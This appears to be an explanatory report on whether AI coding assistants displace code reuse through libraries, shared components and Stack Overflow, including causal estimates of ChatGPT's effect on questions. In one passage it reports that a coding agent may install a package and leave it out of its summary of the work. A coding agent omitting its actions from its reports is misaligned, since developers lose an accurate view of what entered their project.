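# Do AI coding assistants displace code reuse? Libraries, shared components and developer knowledge sites

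## What code reuse is, and what would count as displacement

Code reuse is the practice of building software from existing code or solutions instead of writing them anew. *Software Reuse in the Generative AI Era* (Mikkonen and Taivalsaari, 2025) traces the idea to the 1968 NATO conference that introduced the term "software engineering", and cites a 1984 estimate that only about 15% of code was specific to the program it was in. Yet reuse stayed low for decades, largely because programmers had few ways to find or obtain components written by strangers. The World Wide Web changed that, and by July 2023 npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, held more than 3.3 million packages.

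AI coding assistants, meaning any AI tools that write or suggest code, may again change how programmers reuse code. An assistant can write in seconds what a programmer would once have taken from an existing source, which would displace reuse. It can also find existing code and fit it into a program, which would increase reuse. Telling these effects apart requires a clear definition of reuse and a clear baseline for comparison.

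### Four ways to reuse code

Suppose a program receives the text "5 March 2026" and has to turn it into a date that it can sort and subtract. Instead of working out the rules, a programmer can call a library (also known as a package), which is code published for other programs to use. They install a date package from a public registry, such as npm or its Python counterpart, PyPI, and add a line called an import that brings the package into the current file. The project now has a dependency, meaning it declares that it needs this package to run or be built. Importing the same package in a second file does not add a new dependency.

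A shared component is code within one organisation or repository (the stored files and change history of a software project) that several parts of the software can call. For example, if the billing team has a function for reading dates, the payroll team can use it instead of writing another.

The programmer might also copy a snippet of a dozen lines from another project or from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Or they might only look up a solution, learn from it that Americans put the month before the day, and write their own code.

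Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, similarly divide reuse in open source software into dependency-based, copy-based and knowledge-based reuse. They found that 80% of nearly 108 million projects contained at least one file that had appeared earlier in another project. The count covers only exact copies of whole files, including images, so it misses cases where a developer pasted only part of a file.

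These habits leave different traces. A library appears in the project's list of dependencies. A call to a shared component appears in the code, though outsiders often can't see that code. A pasted snippet leaves duplicate text with no pointer to its origin. A post on the blog Stormy's Corner describes a large software company that held more than 70 pasted copies of one popular open source project. The licence allowed this, but if someone had found a security flaw in the code, the company would have had no easy way to hear of it or to fix every copy. Looking something up leaves no trace in the program, only a visit to a web page.

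### How an assistant produces code

Every current coding assistant uses a language model trained on large amounts of text, including public code, documentation and forum discussions. When a programmer asks for a date parser, the model can write one from patterns learned in training, without searching for or downloading anything.

An assistant can also work from files it reads. A coding agent, which runs commands and edits a repository over many steps by itself, can search a whole project and may find the billing team's function. If it does, it may call that function or write another one.

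Agents can also go outside the project and install packages from a registry. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, point out that the developer may not notice. An agent working on a login page may write `import bcrypt`, which brings in a package for protecting passwords, and not mention it when summarizing the work. They cite an observational study by Ong and Vikati, in which three versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received 2,430 open-ended prompts and built a custom solution in 12% of cases. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool, presumably ones where well-known products exist, so the figure may not apply to something as small as a date parser.

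Code written from training patterns is hard to classify because the patterns came from other people's code. Mikkonen and Taivalsaari argue that developers who use it are reusing fragments of the training data. *The fate of "small" open source* (Lawson, 2025) discusses blob-util, Lawson's small JavaScript package for handling blobs (chunks of raw data, such as an image file), which still gets more than five million downloads a week. When Lawson asked Claude for one of the same functions, the answer was close to the package's version, which Lawson thought was probably because the model had trained on it. The resemblance doesn't prove that Claude's version came from blob-util, since the function is a thin wrapper around a feature built into browsers and many programmers would write it in much the same way.

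Even when generated code does derive from existing code, nothing links the copy to its source. Nobody downloaded blob-util to get that function, and a later fix to the package won't reach the generated copy. Much of what people value in reuse depends on that link, including fixes from the original project and credit for the author. It therefore makes sense to count generated code as displacing reuse when it replaces a library call, a shared component, a paste or a lookup, even though it may contain some of the old code.

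### The cost of writing against the cost of reusing

Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, attributes the spread of small packages to easier installation. A dependency saves the work of designing, writing, testing, debugging and maintaining a piece of code. When programmers had to download and install each library by hand, it had to save a lot of work to justify the effort, so libraries were large. Package managers automated installation and removed almost all of that effort, which made tiny packages worth publishing. One of them, escape-string-regexp, is eight lines long. In January 2019, about 30% of npm's 750,000 packages depended on it, directly or through other packages.

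Reusing a package takes more than installing it, though. Someone has to find a suitable one, fit it to the program and keep up with new versions. Reuse also exposes the program to other people's mistakes and malice. Cox treats this risk as an expected cost, the sum of each bad outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. In March 2016, for example, the developer of left-pad, another eight-line package, deleted it from npm and broke the builds of most people using Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. In March 2026 an attacker put code that steals passwords and keys into two versions of LiteLLM, a Python package with over 95 million monthly downloads, according to the Mozilla.ai post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

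Programmers who write code instead of reusing it also have to test and maintain it. Some sometimes preferred to do this even before AI. In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), 15 participants knew of algorithms that people had implemented themselves in code bases the participants were familiar with. Most of the reasons they gave concerned missing or inadequate libraries, but some code was too small to justify everything a library would bring with it.

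AI makes it easier to write code instead of reusing it. Ronacher (2025), in *Build It Yourself*, complains about terminal_size, a Rust package that reports the size of a terminal window. It pulls in three or four further packages and has had 26 releases, while Ronacher's own version, in a ten-year-old project, still works without a single update. For small functions like this, Ronacher finds it faster to have ChatGPT or the AI code editor Cursor write the code than to figure out a dependency. O'Reilly's *code generation and the shifting value of software* describes a team that similarly wrote a 200-line internal logging library instead of adding a dependency. Singla and Davis (2026), in *Software Supply Chains are Dead*, argue that attacks have made outside code riskier to rely on just as AI has reduced the effort of writing it locally. They also warn that a local replacement doesn't automatically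 receive the original's later security fixes.

An invented example shows how widely the argument applies. A team needs a function that reads dates in the one format its database produces, and the team also needs to encrypt its customers' files. The figures are hours of work over three years, including the expected hours lost to security problems.

| | Date function | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Library: search | 1 | 4 |
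| Library: integration | 0.5 | 10 |
| Library: updates | 2 | 20 |
| Library: security exposure | 0.5 | 20 |
| Library: total | 4 | 54 |
| Own code: writing by hand | 4 | 400 |
| Own code: testing and review | 2 | 600 |
| Own code: upkeep | 1 | 200 |
| Own code: total | 7 | 1,200 |

Without AI, the team should use a library for both. If AI cuts the writing time to half an hour for the date function and five hours for encryption, and nothing else changes, the date function takes 3.5 hours in total, against 4 for the library, so the team should write it. Encryption takes 805 hours, against 54 for the library. Even if writing the encryption code took no time, testing and upkeep would take 800 hours.

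Testing matters most because broken encryption can look as if it works. Many ciphers need a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. If the program reuses one, an eavesdropper can learn something about the messages, yet every message still encrypts and decrypts correctly. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) explains that the compiler can check a nonce's length but not whether the program has used it before. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written cryptographic code in Python, found vulnerability rates of 56–89% even with prompts that explicitly called for security. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so these rates are a poor guide to how often today's models write vulnerable code.

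The problem of telling good code from bad is more durable. In Conffab's *what is the point of libraries now that you can just generate* (2025), a programmer reports generating cryptographic code that worked, but that someone who isn't a cryptographer had no grounds to trust. MITRE, an American research organisation, advises device makers to use libraries that independent laboratories have examined, including for side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). If AI made this checking cheap too, the 600 in the table would shrink and so would the library's advantage, though in this example upkeep alone costs more than the library.

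AI can also reduce the time it takes to reuse code. If an agent finds and integrates the date library in fifteen minutes, instead of the hour and a half in the table, the library's total drops to 2.75 hours and the team should go back to using it. Faster AI coding therefore doesn't settle the question by itself, because it also matters which tasks AI speeds up most.

### Substitutes, complements and scale

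AI coding is a substitute for code reuse if developers reuse less code when AI coding gets cheaper, and a complement if they reuse more. Economists likewise call coffee a substitute for tea because people buy less tea when coffee gets cheaper, and printers a complement to ink because people buy more ink when printers get cheaper.

The amount of reuse can rise even when the share of projects reusing code falls. Suppose 60 of 100 projects use a certain library. AI then doubles the number of projects to 200, and the share using the library falls to 40%. The library is now used in 80 projects, a third more than before. The fall in the share is the substitution effect, which would have cut use from 60 projects to 40 if the total had stayed at 100. The increase in the number of projects is the scale effect, which doubles those 40 to 80. With twice as many projects, total use would decline only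 if the share fell below 30%.

A study of shares and a study of totals can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right. The share is the better guide to how programmers now work, but the total matters more to a maintainer (someone who looks after a package) who wants to know whether anybody still depends on it.

Displacement means less reuse than there would have been without AI. Comparing reuse with last year's level isn't enough to measure it, because reuse was already changing before AI assistants arrived. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard displacement is to observe. The study counted pastes from outside the code editor in two years of logs from 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant made by JetBrains, which also makes the editors. The monthly count rose by about 1 paste each month among the AI users and by 0.4 among the others.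 Without the second group, the whole rise among AI users might have been attributed to AI.

Even so, it's unclear what the difference means. The developers chose whether to use the assistant, and those who never used it may have used ChatGPT in a browser. The logs also don't show whether pasted code came from Stack Overflow or a chat window, so the measure counts AI-written code as reuse, even though such code may be replacing reuse.

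### Use and engagement

A package can gain users while its maintainers hear from fewer of them. Use means that a program runs on the package or contains its code. Engagement is direct contact with a project or community, such as reading its documentation, asking questions, reporting bugs or buying its products. Using a package once involved some engagement, because a developer generally had to read about it first. Now an agent can install the package without the developer ever opening its website. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this gap between use and engagement.

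Lawson wrote blob-util's documentation as a tutorial, to teach people JavaScript as well as to explain the package. A developer who gets the function from Claude never sees the tutorial, and neither does one whose agent installs blob-util, although the install still counts as a download. On Stack Overflow, the number of new questions has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared. This is a loss of engagement, but programmers may still be using the content of old answers through a model trained on them.

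An assistant can displace some kinds of reuse and encourage others, even for the same developer. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), developers at companies reported that assistants had replaced their use of Stack Overflow and Google, but also that they had used the assistants to find out which packages were available.

Evidence on displacement could point to any of three outcomes. Programmers may reuse less, replacing libraries, shared components and answers from knowledge sites with generated code. They may reuse as much as before but engage with it less, so that packages are downloaded as often but fewer people read their code or documentation. Or they may reuse more, because agents install code that people wouldn't have bothered to look for, or because more software is being written. The outcome could also vary by type of code. For example,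 small date packages could disappear from dependency lists while encryption libraries spread.

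## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT: how far questions fell and how much ChatGPT caused

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened Stack Overflow to the public in September 2008. Unpaid programmers answer questions there. Readers vote answers up or down, the person who asked can accept one, and moderators close duplicate questions. By August 2026 the archive held roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

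Answers on Stack Overflow stay public, so each new question adds to the supply of solutions that programmers can paste or look up. The number of new questions therefore measures one kind of engagement with the site and how fast that supply grows, but not how many people still use the old answers. Most visitors have never done much besides read. Stack Overflow (2025) found in its annual developer survey that 68% of respondents had never asked, answered, voted or commented, or did so less than once a year.

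### The fall in questions

The best source for question counts is the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the databases of Stack Overflow and the other question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly counts from the Data Explorer as of 24 October 2026. Questions peaked at 207,169 in March 2014. They were down to 109,120 in November 2022, effectively the last month before ChatGPT, which came out on the 30th. They then dropped to 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026, the latest full month. There were 808 in the first 24 days of October, so that month's total was probably around 1,000 too.

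Measured in questions, nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT. But the site took more than eight years to lose 47% of its monthly questions, and then lost 99% of the rest in less than four. The yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) show the fall speeding up:

| Year | New questions | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | |
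| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

### Why published counts disagree

Other reports give different question counts for the same months. The count for December 2025 has been reported as 3,862 and as 6,866, and there are at least four figures for July 2026. Most of the disagreement probably comes from when people ran the query and whether they counted deleted questions.

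The usual query counts only questions that still exist. Authors and moderators keep deleting questions, so a month's count tends to shrink after the month ends. PPC Land's figure of 1,442 for July dates from the first days of August. About a week later, *Stack Overflow快死了！新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, put July at 1,304. By late October the count was 1,175, almost a fifth below PPC Land's figure. Old months change much less. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses a copy of the data ending in 2022, has 209,224 questions for March 2014, only 1% more than the Data Explorer has now.

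Deletions could explain how both odd figures for December 2025, 3,862 and 6,866, can be right. The 3,862 looks like an early count that deletions had reduced to 3,314 by August. The 6,866 may come from a separate Data Explorer query described on the blog wiert.me, which includes deleted questions, or from a similar query. If so, 44% of the month's questions had already been deleted by the time of the 3,862 count.

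Deletion can't be the whole story, however, because some months have grown:

| Month | Early August 2026 | Mid-August 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,935 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 3,312 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,072 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,304 | 1,175 |

Somebody may have restored deleted questions, or the site may have changed which posts it classifies as questions. Cornelißen notes that the counts vary with the query date but doesn't explain the increases. *Questions Humans Still Ask* (Poleg, 2026) avoids the problem by querying the site once for each finished month and storing the result, though any anomaly in that day's count stays in the data.

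The lowest figure in circulation, about 300 questions a month, appears to cover only the first few days of January 2026. On 5 January, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported it as the monthly volume. The full month had 2,910 questions, or 94 a day, and at that rate the site would have received about 300 in the first three days.

For the long-run trend, the choice of figure hardly matters. Even 6,866 questions would be only 3% of the peak.

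### A causal estimate for the first six months

Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT, and other changes were affecting it too, so although the timing points to ChatGPT, it doesn't show how much of the decline ChatGPT caused. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) is the most careful attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect. It compares weekly posts (questions and answers combined) on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, from January 2022 to the end of May 2023.

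Two of these, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, are programming sites. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, so people there needed a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location) to reach it. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, take university-level and research-level mathematics questions. The free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics in early 2023, scoring in the bottom fifth of test-takers on advanced high-school exams, so people had little reason to ask it about research problems.

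The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Stack Overflow went from about 60,000 posts a week to about 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, a fall of a third. Some of that fall would have happened without ChatGPT. If posts on the comparison sites fell by 11% over the same months, the same percentage fall would have left Stack Overflow with about 53,400 posts a week. The actual 40,000 is 25% lower, and that 25% would be the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

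With five sites and more than 70 weeks of data, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this with a regression:

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \epsilon_{p,t}$$

Here α represents how busy each platform *p* normally is, and λ represents whatever affected all the platforms in week *t*, such as a holiday. "Treated" equals one for Stack Overflow in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and zero otherwise, so β is the extra change on Stack Overflow. The last term, ε, is whatever the others leave unexplained. The estimate of β was −0.163. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means posts were e<sup>−0.163</sup>, or 0.85, times what they would otherwise have been, a reduction of 15%.

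That is an average over the whole period after release, and the effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT. In separate weekly estimates, a steady decline began about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Most accounts of the study quote the 25% figure.

For questions alone, the average reduction was only 10%, and the estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The long monthly series covers only questions, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to it exactly.

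#### Whether the comparison holds

The result depends on the assumption that Stack Overflow and the other sites would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but they did move in similar ways during most of 2022. The estimate also held when the researchers started the data in 2019 and when they allowed each platform its own trend. The Russian site is the most worrying comparison because the invasion of Ukraine began in the middle of the baseline period, but the findings held without the Russian and Chinese sites.

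Burtch and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, used a different statistical method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. The two studies disagree about whether new or experienced users cut back more.

Survey answers also suggest, though more weakly, that ChatGPT reduced activity on the site. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than non-users of the same age, experience, job and programming language. The survey mostly reached people who still used the site, so it would have missed many who had left because of ChatGPT.

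#### Popular languages fell further

If programmers were replacing Stack Overflow with ChatGPT, questions should have fallen most in the languages where ChatGPT gave the best answers. ChatGPT was trained on far more code in popular languages than in obscure ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured how much the trend in posts about each of 69 programming languages changed after ChatGPT's release. Posts about Python and JavaScript were among those that fell most. Languages with more projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, tended to have larger falls (the correlation between the number of projects and the change in posts was −0.45).

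Substitution by ChatGPT would produce this pattern, and a general dislike of Stack Overflow wouldn't obviously do so. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, because the comparison sites label their posts differently and the researchers had to compare each language with its own past. Popular languages also have the largest communities elsewhere and the most questions already answered, either of which could have steepened their decline.

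#### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as the minimum reduction in posts caused by ChatGPT. Some Russian and Chinese programmers used it through VPNs, and some people must have asked it about mathematics. If ChatGPT reduced posts on the comparison sites by 5%, for example, then Stack Overflow's posts were 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%, of what they would have been without it, a reduction of about 29%. Any posts that people wrote with ChatGPT and got past the moderators would also hide part of the loss.

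These arguments only address ways the 25% estimate could be too low. It could also be too high if something else reduced activity on Stack Overflow in early 2023 but not on the other sites, because the method would count that drop as part of ChatGPT's effect. There is no obvious candidate, but the comparison can't rule one out.

The study also provides little evidence about what happened later. Weekly posts had fallen to about 30,000 by May 2024, but the analysis doesn't extend that far because no unaffected group was left for comparison. By then, people in Russia and China could use models at least as good as the original ChatGPT, and models had become much better at mathematics. The 25% finding applies to ChatGPT's first six months, before most programmers had an assistant that could read their files or run their code.

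### Other explanations for the decline

People who doubt that AI killed Stack Overflow usually point out that the decline started earlier, and they are right that it did, but accounts differ on when. Slashdot dates it to 2014, when the site began closing questions more aggressively. Yet the yearly total stayed above two million through 2017 and peaked in 2016. Orosz (2025), in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, sees a steady fall from about June 2020, after a short surge at the start of the pandemic. Posts including answers were already falling in 2016. Whichever date is best, the early decline was slow, and the causal study compares Stack Overflow with other sites over the same weeks partly to avoid counting a decline of this kind as ChatGPT's work. Against the earlier trend of about 7,000 fewer weekly posts each year, the loss of 20,000 in six months was roughly three years' worth.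 (The paper says more than five, which doesn't fit its own round figures.)

Part of the early decline may reflect the site's success. Several commenters on Slashdot argued that most of the questions that met the site's standards had already been asked, so newcomers could find answers without posting. Questions would then fall without any drop in reuse. This explanation is weaker after 2022, because programmers kept encountering new languages, versions and tools that confused them.

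#### Strict moderation

Complaints about moderation are older than ChatGPT, and there is evidence for them. An earlier PPC Land article (2026) cites a study of 968 posts by new users. In 49% of cases, moderators closed the question, nobody replied, or the post got a negative score without explanation. Many Slashdot commenters say they tried to contribute, had an answer deleted over some rule, and gave up.

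Strict moderation does not easily explain the timing of the collapse, because the site had been strict for years and still received over 1.3 million questions in 2022. Three of the four comparison sites in the causal study also belong to Stack Exchange, so a change across the whole network would have affected them too. Moderation may still have added to ChatGPT's effect, because people who had never enjoyed asking on Stack Overflow had little reason to stay once a chatbot offered the same help without closing their questions as duplicates.

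#### Discord, Telegram, Reddit and video

Orosz also argues that Stack Overflow stopped keeping up with its rivals. Around 2020, developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed, and one of Orosz's readers thought younger programmers preferred to get answers from videos. This fits the slow decline from 2020 but fits the sudden drop of early 2023 poorly. A move to Discord could explain that drop only if many people moved in the same few months and Russian programmers and mathematicians didn't.

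Reddit, a discussion site, also has large programming communities. An interviewee in Techzine suggested that it differs from Stack Overflow because engineers go there for conversations they want to have with other humans, whereas a "soul-less robot" will do for a technical answer. If that's right, fewer of Stack Overflow's questions moved to Reddit than it might seem. Confirming this would require counting technical questions on Reddit and Discord. A later migration to these sites could also have added to the decline after the causal study ended.

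#### The ban on AI answers

Stack Overflow effectively banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of ChatGPT's release. The ban is unlikely to explain the fall, because it targeted answers and the long monthly series counts questions. It probably did remove some posts, but those wouldn't have existed without ChatGPT.

A later dispute over the ban disrupted the site. In June 2023 the company told moderators not to use AI-detection tools, and more than 70% of Stack Overflow's moderators joined a strike that lasted until August. The causal study's data stop in May, so the strike can't have affected its 25% figure. The strike also seems unlikely to explain why fewer questions survived, since moderators are the people who close them.

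### How much of the fall the estimate covers

Applying the 25% to the 109,120 questions of November 2022 gives a loss of about 27,000 questions a month. Monthly questions fell by about 206,000 between the peak and September 2026, which divides up as follows:

| Part of the fall | Questions a month | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT's release | 98,000 | 48% |
| Covered by the causal estimate | 27,000 | 13% |
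| Since the release, but not covered by the estimate | 81,000 | 39% |

The middle row overstates ChatGPT's effect because it applies an estimate for all posts to questions. Using the 10% average for questions alone lowers the figure to 11,000, or 5% of the total. With either estimate, the effect found in the study explains at most about a quarter of the fall since ChatGPT came out. The argument that AI caused the rest relies on timing.

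The timing is still fairly persuasive evidence of ChatGPT's effect. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year, which probably overstates the underlying decline because the pandemic had pushed up the 2020 total. Even at that rate, the site would still have been busy in September 2026, with about 58,000 questions, but it received 969. The earlier decline could therefore explain nearly half of the drop since November 2022.

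According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of survey respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, while the yearly fall in questions grew from 41% to 73%. AI is very likely the main reason questions fell, though nobody has measured how much of the fall after May 2023 it caused.

Some of ChatGPT's effect would also be indirect. Orosz describes a vicious circle in which fewer questions mean fewer up-to-date answers, so search engines send fewer visitors, who then ask fewer questions. Once that starts, the number of questions can keep falling even if AI stops improving. Changes to search engines can also reduce visits. PPC Land cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which Google's AI-written summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared. Programmers who rely on these summaries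 can skip Stack Overflow without using a coding assistant.

### Where developers now look for help

Stack Overflow's newest developer survey, from 2026, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). In the company's summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents say they search online for answers and 70% say they ask an AI. These groups overlap, and people who search online no longer necessarily read the page the answer came from. For specific answers, people also turn to their colleagues (72%), the code itself (63%) and documentation (60%). 64% say they visit Stack Overflow less often for simple questions.

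Some people also visit Stack Overflow because of AI. In the 2026 survey, 16% said they visit more often because they want to check the source of an AI's answer, a smaller share than the year before. In 2025, about 35% said at least some of their visits resulted from a problem with an AI tool. These visitors use old answers to check or fix AI-generated ones, so for them the site's archive complements the assistant, even if they never post.

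Frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data points out, so it isn't a random sample of programmers. The figures probably understate how many programmers have stopped visiting, because those who left for good had less chance to answer.

With that caveat, reading seems to have fallen much less than asking. In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents visited Stack Overflow daily. In 2025, 25% visited daily or almost daily. Over the same two years, the annual number of new questions fell by 86%. The respondents weren't the same people and the wording may have differed, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two declines.

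### Selling the archive

The Dutch investment company Prosus bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in June 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow laid off 58 people in May 2023 and 28% of its staff that October. Its business has since shifted from attracting visitors to selling its existing content. According to 机器之心, it licenses its data to OpenAI and other AI companies, and has put up barriers against automated copying to push AI companies into negotiating.

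Stack Overflow describes the decline as a change in how people reach its knowledge. Its head of community wrote in an October 2026 statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that the site's content trains models and makes assistants more reliable. If so, programmers still use the old answers through those models, but the statement includes no data on how often. It also gives no revenue figures, so it doesn't show whether licensing makes up for the lost visitors.

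Licensing old answers has limits as a business. Users posted them under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse the text if they credit the author and share adapted versions on the same terms. PPC Land argues that this leaves Stack Overflow with less bargaining power than a site like Reddit. The archive is also ageing. A company that wants to train a model on questions about this year's tools will find fewer than a thousand new ones a month, and the conversations that replaced them are in private chat logs. Cornelißen points out that five colleagues may now ask their assistants the same question and get five slightly different answers, which a sixth colleague can't look up.

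Stack Overflow has responded with Stack Overflow for Agents, a service that was in beta testing by October 2026. Coding agents can use it to share solutions and check each other's, so one agent's answer could save another from solving the same problem. If the service becomes widely used, programmers' tools could go back to reusing public answers, without any programmer having asked a question.

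## Which questions and which contributors left Stack Overflow

The damage from Stack Overflow's decline depends on which questions people took to ChatGPT instead, and on whether the people who used to answer them are still active on the site. If nobody posts a question about a new problem, people who run into the problem later won't find an answer in the public archive. Losing a repeated question matters much less, because the answer is already there.

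The questions Stack Overflow lost to ChatGPT can't all have been exact repeats. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up about 3% of posts, far less than the 25% reduction they attribute to ChatGPT. Many other questions are repeats in a looser sense. A programmer whose loop skips every other item may not find an older question about that exact loop, but the site probably has several explanations of the same mistake.

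### New combinations of topics

Simin Li of Tulane University and Neha Sharma of the Wharton School count a question as novel if its tags, the labels such as "python" or "regex" that users attach to it, have never appeared together before. For example, if people have often asked about Python and spreadsheets but never about using the two with a particular cloud service, the first question with all three tags is novel and later ones are not.

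Li and Sharma applied this test to about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. According to Knowledge at Wharton, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, after ChatGPT's release, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. After seven months, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Li and Sharma call this "selective substitution", meaning that programmers took basic problems to AI tools and kept asking other people about unfamiliar ones.

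These percentages imply that the site would otherwise have received about 80,000 questions a month on existing topics and 43,000 novel ones. The novel share would then have gone from 35% to 39%, mostly because there were fewer familiar questions. (Li and Sharma also report a rise of 8.6 percentage points within four months, which is larger, so that figure probably uses a different period or baseline.)

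A question can have a new combination of tags without describing a new problem. Someone can add an unusual tag to an old question, and two people can tag the same bug differently. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, used a much narrower test and counted only questions with a tag that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. In the year after the release, such tags appeared on only 2–3% of questions from people who had been posting before it. Most of Li and Sharma's novel questions therefore probably combined technologies that already existed.

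Some questions also stayed on Stack Overflow because early ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. The fastest-growing tags in Kim and colleagues' data included next.js13, spring-boot-3 and php-8.2, all for software versions released in late 2022. The first ChatGPT's training data couldn't have covered those versions, so even simple questions about them could still need a human answer. A current coding agent can read the new documentation and test its answer by running code, so the questions that needed a human in 2023 are a poor guide to which ones do now.

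### When the share rises and the number falls

Suppose a site receives 1,000 questions a month, of which 350 are novel. A few years later it receives 500, of which 200 are novel. The novel share has risen from 35% to 40%, but the site receives 150 fewer novel questions a month. At a 40% share, the number of novel questions falls below the original 350 whenever the total is below 875.

In Li and Sharma's data, the number of novel questions rose along with their share, but the rise in number can't have lasted. Even if all 17,915 questions in December 2024 were novel, that was 58% fewer than the 43,000 novel questions a month implied for the period around ChatGPT's release in 2022. The 969 questions of September 2026 would be about 2% of that level, even if all of them were novel.

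The mix of questions also shifted toward harder ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tracked questions from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. They used an AI model to sort 54,600 Python questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. The advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the basic share fell from about a third to 6.7%. In the three years after the release, the number of questions across 30 programming languages fell to about 80% below its earlier trend.

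If Python questions also fell by 80%, then 20 remained for every 100 asked before ChatGPT. Among these, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by more than a quarter, from 15 to about 11, while their share more than tripled. The real drop was probably larger, because the trend was already heading down. The whole site received 96% fewer questions in December 2025 than in November 2022. If Python questions fell by that much, only about two advanced questions would remain for every 15 asked before.

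There is reason for some caution about the difficulty labels. Four people first labelled 324 questions by hand, and all four agreed on only 124. Han and colleagues checked the AI model against those 124, which were presumably the clearest cases. But they got similar results with a different model, and the code in people's questions also became somewhat more complex, with about 5% more branches and loops by the end of the period than expected from the earlier trend.

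Han and colleagues also conclude that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in topics with plenty of existing material for a model to learn from. That is plausible, but their figures support it less firmly than their wording suggests. The share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week for common tags and 0.11 points for rare ones. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the estimate for rare tags is bound to be noisier because they account for about 0.2% of all tags on the questions. The stronger evidence is that programming languages with more questions before ChatGPT tended to lose questions faster.

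### Votes and quality

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested whether the questions that moved to ChatGPT were mainly bad ones. They subtracted each post's downvotes from its upvotes five weeks after it appeared, and called it good if the result was positive, bad if negative and neutral if zero. The share of bad questions stayed flat, when it should have fallen if people had mainly taken bad questions elsewhere. The share of good questions rose slightly for a short time, mostly as the neutral share fell, and the pattern for answers didn't change. They also found no effect on votes when they compared Stack Overflow with the other sites.

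This can be true even if the remaining questions were newer and harder, because votes measure how readers receive a post. A clear beginner's question can attract many upvotes because many people have the same problem, while a difficult question about an obscure database may get none because hardly anyone understands it. The votes are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT displaced only low-quality posts, at least until May 2023, but they can't show whether it displaced questions already answered in the archive.

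### Experienced and inexperienced users

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also divided posts by how many times the author had posted before. Their estimates, converted into percentages, give the average reduction over the first six months, relative to three other Stack Exchange sites:

| Author's earlier posts | Reduction in weekly posts |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1–10 | 22% |
| 11–100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

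Posting fell by almost the same amount among people with a few earlier posts and people with dozens. It fell somewhat less among the most prolific users, and least among first-time posters.

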